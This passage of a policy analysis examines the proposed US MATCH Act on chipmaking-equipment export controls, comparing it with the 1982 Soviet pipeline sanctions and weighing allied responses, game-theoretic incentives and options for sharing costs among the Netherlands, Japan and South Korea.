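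These rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and most of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The rules therefore covered equipment from American toolmakers' own factories in Singapore and Malaysia, but not equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries whose sales worried US officials most.

South Korea's lack of an exemption was a surprise because Reuters had reported in July 2024 that a draft would exempt it along with Japan and the Netherlands. The usual explanation is that the exempt countries had controls equivalent to the American ones. South Korea had gained the legal power to adopt such controls only in August 2024 and had not used it for advanced chipmaking equipment.

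This can't be the whole explanation, because Iceland was also exempt and has no chipmaking equipment industry to control. The list seems to include governments that Washington trusted to adopt controls if necessary, except for a few that made relevant equipment and had not yet done so. Leaving out South Korea also gave it a reason to adopt similar controls.

South Korean toolmakers make relatively few of the machines concerned, so the rules on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mattered more to South Korea. Those rules had no comparable exemption, and because nearly all HBM is linked to American technology, Samsung and SK Hynix needed American permission to sell it to China.

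### The Soviet gas pipeline

The best-known attempt to impose American export controls on European companies failed within five months. In the early 1980s, Western European countries were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, so General Electric could no longer ship parts for the turbines that would pump the gas.

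European manufacturers could still make turbines, some with General Electric's technology. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies producing equipment under American licences. The order also covered existing contracts.

European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid several companies from complying. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors. In response, the United States cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another American company, to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The court held that the United States had no right under international law to regulate the sale.

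Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed to study energy security and tighten controls on strategic goods, but France denied being party to any such agreement. Soviet gas reached France through the new pipeline in 1984. The American manufacturer Caterpillar lost much of its Soviet pipe-laying machine business to Komatsu of Japan, an early case of backfilling.

### Does the comparison hold?

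In 1982 Washington argued that a turbine made in France was subject to American law because it used American technology. The FDPR applies roughly the same reasoning to a machine made in Japan. Europeans also objected on political grounds. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so they thought he was asking them to give up contracts while American farmers kept theirs. Dutch ministers can make the same complaint about Nvidia's H200 chip.

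ChinaTalk cites the pipeline as a warning but argues that the MATCH Act differs in several ways. Reagan gave the allies little notice, whereas Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital because it would reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, while ChinaTalk considers selling machines to China important to particular companies but not to national security.

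The point about notice is sound, but the one about national security is more doubtful, since a Dutch government that regards a strong ASML as a security asset would not accept it. ChinaTalk also argues that the Netherlands and Japan already implicitly accept American jurisdiction because they let the United States use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against smuggling in other countries. But letting the United States use the rule against a smuggler in Singapore is a much smaller concession than letting it override a licence issued by the Dutch government.

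The biggest difference is probably the degree of dependence on American parts. Europe's turbine makers could finish much of the work with technology they already had, while ASML depends on light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to ship a machine in defiance of Washington, the United States could stop the light source from leaving California without making any extraterritorial claim.

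Support from a company's own government does not protect its business in the United States. Since 1996, the EU has had a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. It updated the statute in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they had too much to lose elsewhere. The EU could add the MATCH Act to the statute, or threaten trade measures under its Anti-Coercion Instrument. ASML would then risk breaking either American or European law.

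### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of the House and Senate introduced versions of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. That month Michael Baumgartner, its Republican sponsor in the House, offered the foreign affairs committee a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved the bill. The provisions below come from the revised text, and negotiators may have changed some of them since.

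| Days after the act becomes law | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Commerce and State Departments begin talks with allies |
| 90 | They finish a review of which equipment and factories to cover |
| 120 | They report to Congress on the talks and on any further incentives that allies need |
| 240 | They certify that all the allies have matching controls, or list those that do not |
| 300 | The latest deadline, if the Commerce Secretary grants the one extension allowed |
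| Five years | The act expires |

The original bill reportedly gave allies 150 days, and the revised bill gives them 240. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the original deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the revised one on 28 August, or 27 October with the extension. The revised deadline is long enough for a process like the Dutch one in 2023, which took 177 days. It would also give Chinese factories longer to stock up. At the rate ASML expects to sell to China in 2026, its sales there over the additional 90 days would total about €2.2 billion.

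The act covers "key chokepoint" equipment, which it defines as equipment or components that no Chinese company makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The review would decide what qualifies, but Congress sets a minimum that includes two whole categories of the American control list, as well as immersion DUV machines less precise than those already on it.

Tom's Hardware described immersion DUV as the only equipment left under the countrywide ban, and it does seem to be the main addition to American rules. The change is larger for allies. Tokyo Electron's more advanced etching and deposition tools are probably also in those two categories. Japan requires licences for many of these tools but has no published presumption of denial, which the act would require.

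Stricter controls would apply to "key" factories, which are advanced chip factories in China, certain facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and the facilities of any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment. Suppliers could not send these factories any item subject to American law, and would need a licence for servicing. Including Chinese toolmakers would close the gap that Kevin Wolf described to the Senate in 2023.

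The substitute exempts existing factories in China as long as they belong to companies headquartered elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep equipping their current Chinese plants, subject to existing rules. The exemption would not cover new plants, and an existing plant would lose it if sold to a Chinese buyer, which lowers the plant's resale value.

Allies could match the American controls by adopting them or by adopting "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The Netherlands could therefore keep a country-neutral list and refuse every Chinese application, without naming China, creating an Entity List or announcing a presumption of denial. American officials would watch the results and would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had materially weakened its own, including through the way it handles licences.

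If the departments could not certify every allied supplier, the Commerce Secretary would have to extend American controls to equipment from the countries on the list. The substitute suggests claiming jurisdiction over the machines, removing the existing exemptions for allies, or restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. The Secretary could also rely on General Prohibition 10, an American rule against servicing or otherwise dealing with illegally exported goods.

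Officials could easily establish jurisdiction, because the substitute covers foreign products with any controlled American content. It also covers products containing chips made with American technology, and presumes that link instead of requiring officials to prove it. They would need little investigation to show that the Japanese machine in the earlier example is covered.

The certification must cover every country outside the adversary group that makes key equipment or, on a broad reading, its components. Besides the Netherlands and Japan, this could easily include Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. If each of the eight had an independent 90% chance of complying in time, the chance that all eight would comply would be only 43% (0.9⁸). A single failure would trigger an American licence requirement for servicing at key factories, even by companies from countries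 that had complied. Officials could then lift the requirement for those countries, but the substitute does not oblige them to.

The Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy agreed and an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The Secretary could not use the extension in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones. This wording is likely to make it harder for American diplomats to persuade the Dutch that the policy concerns only security.

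The controls in the bill would expire after five years, although Congress could renew them, so ChinaTalk's description of them as almost immutable is too strong. The expiry date also gives Chinese factories and allied toolmakers a reason to wait. A five-year limit might make the ban easier for a Dutch minister to accept, but a Chinese factory with a three-year stock of machines would need to manage for only two more years.

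### Where the bill stands

The sponsors attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before.

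On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. That evening, Mike Rogers, a Republican from Alabama, put forward the negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included the MATCH Act.

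In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, as saying that negotiators had softened the act since its original version. It would still ban the use of American technology in currently permitted exports of several critical tools to China. The defence bill also contains two other measures on AI chips, one giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips and the other requiring companies to track them.

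The House could vote the same week, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). As of 9 December, the act still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

Much of the final momentum came from a scandal over chips rather than chipmaking machines. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. Better controls on Dutch lithography would not have prevented the alleged diversion, but a legislator who wants to look firm on China before the recess has little reason to separate the two issues.

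### Who wants the act and who opposes it

Baumgartner says the act would stop China from buying the world's best chipmaking machines, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The act's Senate sponsors are Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. Supporters also appeal to fairness, because American toolmakers gave up business expecting allies to follow.

The argument about fairness is reasonable, but ChinaTalk supports it with a doubtful claim that servicing tools in China provides as much as 25% of some allied companies' income. ASML's published accounts imply that this work provides about 4% of its sales. American toolmakers would both gain and lose from the act. It would restrain their competitor Tokyo Electron, but it would also tighten the rules on their own remaining sales to China and make American parts less attractive to foreign manufacturers.

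The Dutch government has opposed the Match Act at every stage. Trade minister Sjoerdsma came away irritated in June from ministers' second visit to Washington in a short period, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026). He cut short a trade mission in the Gulf to return to the US on 9 December and lobby against the act (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the act "extremely unwise" and considers it unnecessary because of the existing rules and agreements. He has promised to "do whatever it takes to convince our American friends".

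The Dutch have verbal support from Europe. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said in early December that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them on one another. Germany and France have also sided with the Dutch, but neither has yet had to risk its own exports for ASML.

Japan's and South Korea's interests are easier to identify than their public positions. Nikon and Tokyo Electron would lose business in China. But Japan also has reason to avoid an open quarrel with Washington, because it depends on American military protection and China is restricting Japan's mineral supplies. South Korea avoids the worst danger because its existing factories are exempt, and it still benefits from the restrictions on CXMT and YMTC.

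ASML argues that the act would hasten China's development of its own machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, nearly all that ASML expects to sell in China this year. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion and thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines to other customers. At the 56% gross margin used earlier for 2026, Morningstar's range means €2.8–3.9 billion of lost gross profit a year, or €0.7–1.0 billion if other customers buy three-quarters of the machines.

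Beijing condemned the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In Chinese state media, Zhang quotes experts who describe ASML as caught in a strategic dilemma between American pressure and its Chinese business. The act would sharpen that dilemma. Under the April substitute, BIS must write to the heads of allied toolmakers setting out their obligations under American law if the fallback takes effect. Such a letter would help ASML explain to Chinese customers why it had stopped deliveries, but it would also document that the company was carrying out the kind of foreign law that China's April regulations punish companies for carrying out.

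### Do threats produce agreement?

In the earlier two-country example, a penalty above 2.2 would make B join. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance of A carrying out the threat, the penalty has to exceed 4.4.

A law with a deadline makes the threat more believable, because the president cannot easily trade it away. ChinaTalk adds that China might retaliate less, because the president could tell Beijing that Congress had left him no choice. It cites as a precedent the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, by which Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union, and says that the reaction was minimal. But the Soviet Union cancelled a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 and allowed far fewer Jews to emigrate, although the amendment was meant to help them leave. China may not care much which branch of the US government imposes a restriction.

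The MATCH Act's threat has another weakness, which is that its main penalty is the control itself. Suppose B refuses to join and A successfully applies the same control to B's companies. B still gets the full two years of delay, worth 2 to it, and still loses 2 in sales. The remaining cost is Chinese retaliation, which depends on whom China blames. If China blames A and p falls from 0.25 to 0.1, B's result is

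2 − 2 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.4

B would get −1 by joining voluntarily. It is better off being forced, because it loses the same sales but can tell Beijing that it objected. If China instead punishes B's companies for obeying an American law and p rises to 0.4, being forced gives B −1.6, and it should join voluntarily. An ally that expects to lose the sales anyway will therefore consider carefully how Beijing would react to each choice.

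An ally that refuses to match American controls loses authority over its own export licences, and the Dutch seem to value this authority a good deal. In October 2023 the United States cut to zero the share of American content needed for its rules to cover certain older immersion DUV machines going to advanced factories in China. The US rule would no longer apply if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government for those licences instead of the American one.

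The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines are the best evidence that US pressure can produce agreement, but they also show how limited that agreement may be. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for the machines but kept the right to approve sales, whereas the MATCH Act would require refusals. Chinese factories had already stocked up by the time the Dutch controls were in place.

| American pressure | What allies did next |
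| --- | --- |
| October 2022: controls on American companies, then private talks | The Netherlands and Japan agreed to controls in January 2023 |
| October 2023: jurisdiction over some older Dutch immersion machines | The Netherlands took over the licensing in September 2024 |
| July 2024: reports that Washington might apply the FDPR to ASML and Tokyo Electron | Both countries added controls in September 2024 |
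| December 2024: wider FDPR, with exemptions for 33 countries | The Netherlands and Japan announced more controls in January 2025; South Korea had adopted none on this equipment by March |
| June 2025: Kessler's public threat of unilateral action | The EU extended its common list in September, mostly with items the Dutch already controlled |
| April 2026: the MATCH Act | The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June but formally rejected the act in November |

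Agreement followed several of these steps, but talks continued throughout and other countries were adopting some of the same controls under "Wassenaar minus one", so we cannot know how much each threat contributed. Still, the allies conceded most when the request was narrow, the talks were private and they could present the result as their own decision. The MATCH Act is broad and public, and its deadline would make any Dutch concession look like giving in to US pressure.

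South Korea's case is consistent with the calculation above. Once American rules applied to South Korean equipment, Seoul had less reason to adopt its own controls, because they would have stopped few additional sales and drawn China's attention. However, three months was a short time to judge by, especially because South Korea was in a political crisis after its president briefly declared martial law in December 2024.

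An American negotiator could fairly reply that four years of quiet persuasion have left servicing largely unrestricted. The act might also win concessions before it takes effect. For example, Sjoerdsma could offer tighter licensing of parts for SMIC's advanced factories in return for a longer deadline or a narrower list of machines. The phrase "same practical effect" would allow such a bargain if the final act keeps it. It is less certain that the Dutch cabinet could accept the bargain after telling parliament that nobody would dictate its policy.

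### Designing out American parts

Extraterritorial rules also give foreign toolmakers a reason to stop using American parts. In 1999, for example, the United States began to license commercial satellites and their components as if they were weapons. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. American manufacturers lost a large share of the world market over the same period, though the end of the telecommunications boom and better European products also contributed.

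The satellite case also shows how difficult it is to keep controlled American parts out of a product. In 2013 the US government penalised the American company Aeroflex for selling controlled electronics without the proper licences. Some of those electronics had ended up in the supposedly unrestricted satellites, and Thales then stopped selling the satellites to Chinese launch customers. A chipmaking machine has far more parts than a satellite, and its maker has to trust what hundreds of suppliers say about the parts they provide.

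The legal threshold for American content affects how much redesign is worthwhile. Suppose a €50 million machine contains €15 million of controlled American parts, or 30% of its value. Under a 25% threshold, replacing €3 million of those parts would free the machine from American jurisdiction. Under the MATCH Act's zero threshold, replacing anything less than the full €15 million would achieve nothing. Even a machine with no American parts would be covered if one of its chips came from a factory with American tools.

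ASML cannot realistically remove all American content from its machines in the next few years. It could buy more lasers for its DUV machines from Gigaphoton of Japan, but its EUV light sources come from San Diego. Every advanced chip factory also uses American tools. Nikon would find removal somewhat easier because it is a smaller maker with nearby Japanese suppliers. Neither company has announced a programme to do this, and there is little public evidence that one exists.

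The clearest signs so far are YMTC's effort to remove American technology and other Chinese customers' requests that foreign suppliers keep US citizens out. A toolmaker can meet such requests gradually, without anyone outside the company noticing, for example by choosing a Japanese pump over an American one when it next updates a model.

American suppliers could lose far more business than the controls cover, because manufacturers prefer to build one design for every customer. ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025. If each contained an American part worth, hypothetically, $1 million, and ASML replaced it in all of them, the supplier would lose $279 million a year. About two-thirds of that, or $186 million, would be on machines sold outside China.

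A toolmaker benefits from removing American parts only if its own government then allows the sale. If the Netherlands adopts controls as strict as the American ones, ASML would still need a Dutch licence to export a machine with no American parts. The toolmaker benefits most when its government refuses to match US controls and Washington relies on extraterritorial rules instead. Qualifying a new light source or control system takes years, so a manufacturer would start a redesign only if it expected the disagreement to last.

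## Whether allies can rely on Washington, and who pays

Allies face what economists call a commitment problem. An ally that bans a sale to China loses the revenue immediately, but the resulting delay to China's progress builds up over years, and only if Washington keeps its own controls for that long. If an American president later relaxes those controls or trades them away in a deal with Beijing, the ally can lift its ban too, but it may not win back customers who have switched to Chinese machines.

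In the earlier example, country A values a year of delay at 4. Suppose it thinks there is a chance k that its partner will stick to the controls. If the partner does, A gains 3.2 by joining (7.2 of benefit less 4 of cost). If not, A ends up acting alone and loses 2.2. A therefore joins if

3.2 × k − 2.2 × (1 − k) > 0

which requires k to be above about 41%. That sounds easy, but the controls may have to last for years. If the partner has a 70% chance of keeping them each year, its chance of keeping them for three years is only 34% (0.7³), and A stays out although it fears China as much as before. At 80% a year, the chance is 51% and A joins. The example is a little harsh, because it treats a partner that gives up in the third year as if it had never acted.

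### What Washington has changed since January 2025

| American measure | Adopted | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presumption of denial for chips as strong as the H200 | October 2022 | President Trump announced sales in December 2025; BIS began case-by-case review in January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | January 2025 | The Trump administration dropped enforcement in May 2025 and repealed most of the framework in November 2026 |
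| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | Washington promised licences in July 2025 and agreed in August to take 15% of the proceeds |
| Licence requirement for chip-design software | May 2025 | BIS dropped it in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | BIS suspended it in November 2025, and now until 10 January 2027 |
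| Controls on chipmaking equipment | October 2022, last widened in December 2024 | No substantive change |

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen partners, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a default limit of about 50,000 H200 chips for 2025 to 2027 (790 million in total processing performance, or TPP), although companies that met security conditions could get more. Ten EU member states were in the top group, but 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not. The European Commission objected the day the framework was announced.

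Dropping the framework was therefore hardly a betrayal of allies. US partners were among those who had protested before the decision, according to Morrison Foerster. But BIS promised a replacement without saying what it would be, and for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the framework still applied.

Washington's reversals on Nvidia's chips are harder to defend to an ally. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal with China over magnets. By December the president was ready to approve sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance.

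TSMC uses Dutch EUV machines to make the H200, and the Netherlands gave up selling those machines to China. Tan argues that by then letting Nvidia sell the finished chips there, Washington signals that sharing burdens is "a one-way street". The complaint is fair about the money but less so about security, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 gets one chip, while a company that buys a lithography machine can make chips for decades.

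Still, selling chips to China offsets part of the effect of controls on chipmaking machines. If, to use invented numbers, allied controls stopped China from making the equivalent of 1 million H200s a year and Washington licensed sales of 600,000, China would be short only 400,000. Nvidia would gain sales from the licenses, while ASML's lost sales would stay the same.

The affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia, was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it as part of the Trump-Xi truce. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the two-month extension of November 2026 to the truce.

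China made similar concessions at the same time, after trade talks in New York and Washington in September 2026. It extended its pause on measures against 11 American organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). It also continued to suspend a ban on dual-use exports to 16 others on its control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

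These particular concessions did not help Dutch or Japanese companies, but allies did gain from the truce because China also suspended its October 2025 rules on rare earths, which would have applied worldwide. Still, the allies took no part in the talks and cannot know which of its controls Washington will offer next time.

South Korea has a more direct grievance, because its companies invested on the strength of an American promise that lasted 22 months. In October 2023 the South Korean government announced that Samsung and SK Hynix had indefinite American permission to bring US equipment into their Chinese factories. BIS revoked that permission in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and then approved supplies for 2026 only.

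### Tariffs and Greenland

Allies also judge American promises by US policy outside export control. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 20% on goods from the EU, 24% on goods from Japan and 25% on goods from South Korea. By the end of July all three had negotiated rates of about 15% in return for promises of investment and purchases.

In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, with an additional 10% tariff from February, rising to 25% in June, unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland to the United States. He dropped the threat four days later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act less than three months later.

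CSIS thinks such episodes make it politically harder for the Netherlands and Japan to accept new controls, and warns that allies may fear tariffs, or the loss of American weapons and intelligence, if they refuse. ChinaTalk replies that allies did not break with Washington over Greenland or American threats to leave NATO, so they are unlikely to break with it over export rules, which it calls "small potatoes". ChinaTalk is probably right that the alliance would survive the MATCH Act. But a Dutch minister has to win a vote in parliament, and MPs who remember the Greenland tariffs will ask what the Netherlands gets for its cooperation.

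### Fewer people to negotiate with

Allied officials need American counterparts who understand the technology, because agreements on equipment depend on details such as a factor in a formula for lithography machines. CSIS reports that BIS has lost experienced negotiators, restricted travel to Wassenaar Arrangement meetings, and sharply cut its staff's contact with foreign governments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November chip rule, makes the unusual statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS may have lacked the staff to write it, or the White House may have wanted control of a sensitive subject. Either way, an ally asking about a threshold can no longer assume that the agency issuing the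 rule knows why the threshold is there.

The MATCH Act would add to officials' work by requiring them to certify every ally's controls by a deadline. Another bill, the Interagency Coordination and Export Control Act, would let the State, Defense and Energy Departments propose rules themselves when Commerce is slow. CSIS fears that this would send inconsistent signals to foreign governments. It might also give those governments specialists to talk to, if the three departments have kept more of theirs than Commerce has.

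### What stayed in place, and what a law would add

The strongest evidence that allies can rely on Washington is that it has kept its controls on chipmaking equipment. The controls have survived a change of president, a trade war and a truce, even though American toolmakers still lose sales because of them. This commitment matters most to an ally that gave up its own machine sales. But ChinaTalk points out that the Trump administration has considered loosening the controls and has ended the yearly updates begun under President Biden. Without updates, the controls weaken as Chinese companies find ways around them.

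Export controls set by law would be harder for a president to trade away. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which Congress passed after President Carter withdrew recognition from Taiwan. The 1979 act committed the United States to keep supplying the island with defensive weapons, so no president could offer Beijing a complete end to arms sales. But each administration still decides what to sell and when, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told China that it intended to reduce the sales gradually. A president who disliked the MATCH Act could likewise interpret it narrowly or enforce it slowly.

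The same defence bill would also put some limits on chip sales into law. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), which gives sponsor Senator Jim Banks's account, describes a ban of at least 18 months on sending the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

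For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to license exports individually instead of giving blanket approval. Before approving any, it would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert capacity at chip factories, break existing controls or help unauthorised users gain remote access. The H200 would remain available to China case by case, but approval would require more paperwork.

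These provisions would give an ally some of the certainty it wants. However, if the bill became law at the end of 2026, the minimum ban on Blackwell chips would end in mid-2028, while the MATCH Act's controls on machines would last five years. Congress would be asking ASML to give up sales for more than three times as long as it guarantees that Nvidia will. The United States would be bound for the full five years on its own machines, so the terms are fairer between toolmakers than between ASML and Nvidia. None of WBIW's conditions for chip sales requires Washington to consult allies first.

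### Ways to share the cost

In the two-country example, A could bring B in with a payment of 3, but this works less well if B doubts that the money will come. B gets 1.2 by staying out. If it joins, it gets 2 with the payment and −1 without it, so it joins only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 73%. Paying in advance would remove the doubt, but then A would have to trust B.

**Payments to firms.** The United States is the obvious payer because it wants the controls most. While demand elsewhere is strong, ASML might lose €0.7–1.0 billion of gross profit a year under the MATCH Act, which Washington could cover. Its 25% share of $10 billion in H200 sales would bring in $2.5 billion, but compensating allies from that money would give them a stake in the sales they complain about.

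No government is known to have offered ASML or Tokyo Electron money for lost Chinese sales. In 2024 the Dutch government did promise €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, mainly to persuade ASML to keep growing there. Compensation would be harder to justify to voters, because ASML returns billions of euros a year to its shareholders. Governments also can't observe the sales a company would have made, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate them. EU countries would also need the European Commission's approval for state aid.

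Insurance would avoid some of these problems. A fund could pay only when a toolmaker's total sales fell below an agreed level, since losing sales to China costs little during a boom. Suppose a slump comes one year in five and the controls then cost ASML €3 billion of profit. A fund that covered half would pay €1.5 billion in a slump year, or €300 million a year on average.

Under guaranteed purchases, governments or companies promise to buy what China no longer can. The United States tried this in 2023, when its military began buying Japanese seafood for its bases after China banned it. The first order was for just under a tonne of scallops, compared with the more than 100,000 tonnes Japan had sold China the year before.

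Governments can add to demand for lithography machines by subsidising factories that need them. Germany is putting about €5 billion into a TSMC-led plant in Dresden that will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry. Such factories use the DUV machines that Chinese buyers want, and the chips they make reduce Europe's dependence on Chinese suppliers of simple chips. Tan suggests that allies invest in chip assembly plants together, so that no country has to be the first to pay for leaving China. But no promise links the subsidies to export controls, so the Dresden plant will buy what it needs whether or not the Netherlands bans sales to SMIC.

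**Mineral stockpiles and joint supply** would reduce the damage from Chinese retaliation, and they are cheap compared with the other methods. If China's exports of rare earths and magnets came to $3 billion a year, a six-month reserve for all its customers would cost about $1.5 billion, plus storage. Magnets come in thousands of shapes, so governments would have to store mostly raw material and pay for plants to process it.

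Each country's taxpayers and manufacturers currently pay for its own reserves of critical minerals. Japan has had a reserve for decades, and in February 2026 the United States announced a stockpile worth about $12 billion, mainly to supply American manufacturers. A Dutch carmaker has no right to draw on either. Allies have no shared system for minerals such as dysprosium like the one oil-importing countries created after the 1973 embargo. Members of that system, the International Energy Agency, must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and can release them together.

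Exempting an ally from US export rules costs the American budget nothing and lets the ally's companies keep business they would otherwise lose. Washington has used exemptions more than any other reward, most importantly for the 33 countries it left out of its December 2024 equipment rules. But BIS can withdraw an exemption by issuing a new rule, as it did with Samsung and SK Hynix, and the top group of countries in the AI Diffusion Framework lost their privileges before they took effect. An exemption that Congress wrote into law for a fixed number of years would be worth more to allies. The MATCH Act does nearly the reverse, since it could punish an ally by removing exemptions the ally already has, though the Senate version gives more weight to "positive incentives" for allies, according to ChinaTalk.

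Partners can help each other resist Chinese coercion by compensating a country that China punishes, or by threatening to punish China in return. Lithuania got some compensation after China blocked its goods in late 2021 over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. Taiwan set up a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme for Lithuania, and the US Export-Import Bank offered up to $600 million in export credit. Most of this help was loans or investment, and none of it was automatic.

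The G7 created a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion in 2023, through which members share warnings and discuss responses, but it does not oblige them to act. Tan's proposed threat of joint export controls would be a firmer commitment. He notes that the United States and the EU each take 15–16% of China's exports, so together they could do real damage. But they would also harm their own importers, and each member would be tempted to leave the retaliation to the others.

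Aid alone would not persuade a reluctant ally to join. If partners covered all of B's losses from retaliation, its result from joining would rise from −1 to 0, still below the 1.2 it gets by staying out. B would need a further 1.2 to make up for the sales it gives up.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI, from minerals to finished hardware. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration at the first meeting. The Netherlands attended but did not sign. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and by June the European Commission, Germany and Greece had also joined, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). An American official said that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join the same week.

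Members agree in a non-binding declaration to work together on export controls, research funding and supplies of raw materials. The declaration does not require any of them to pay or to ban a sale. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals. ASML expects to sell roughly that much in China every ten days in 2026.

The Netherlands could therefore join in June 2026 without changing its policy on ASML. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that membership offered opportunities for the Dutch economy. According to IO+, likely beneficiaries include the toolmaker ASM and PhotonDelta, a Dutch programme for chips that use light. The Dutch also gained a place to discuss export controls with Washington, and could show that they objected to the MATCH Act's methods, not to cooperation. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc,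 2026) reported that by November they were calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners.

Membership in Pax Silica has brought little protection so far. Negotiators put the MATCH Act into the defence bill less than six months after the Dutch joined. In November, BIS introduced new licence requirements on AI chips for five countries, including Singapore, one of the first signatories. Pax Silica already includes mineral producers and chipmaking countries, so it might still become useful if its members used it to run a shared stockpile or an insurance fund. That would take far more than $250 million and a commitment stronger than a declaration.

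### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a legal procedure for mutual aid in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. The Commission proposed it two years earlier, as China was pressuring Lithuania. The regulation applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy.

The Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. EU governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it is coercion, by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population. If they agree that it is, the Commission tries to negotiate an end to the pressure. If talks fail, it can restrict the other country's imports, exports, investments, services, intellectual property rights or access to public contracts, subject to a vote by national representatives.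 It has about six months to prepare these measures, so the procedure can take a year. When China blocked Nexperia's chips, carmakers were warning of factory closures within four weeks.

The EU did not use the instrument then. Nor did it do so over Greenland, although President Macron called for it and the American threat fitted the definition almost perfectly. Trump withdrew that threat within days, before the procedure could have begun. The prospect of European countermeasures may have influenced him, but so may falling share prices and his talks with Rutte.

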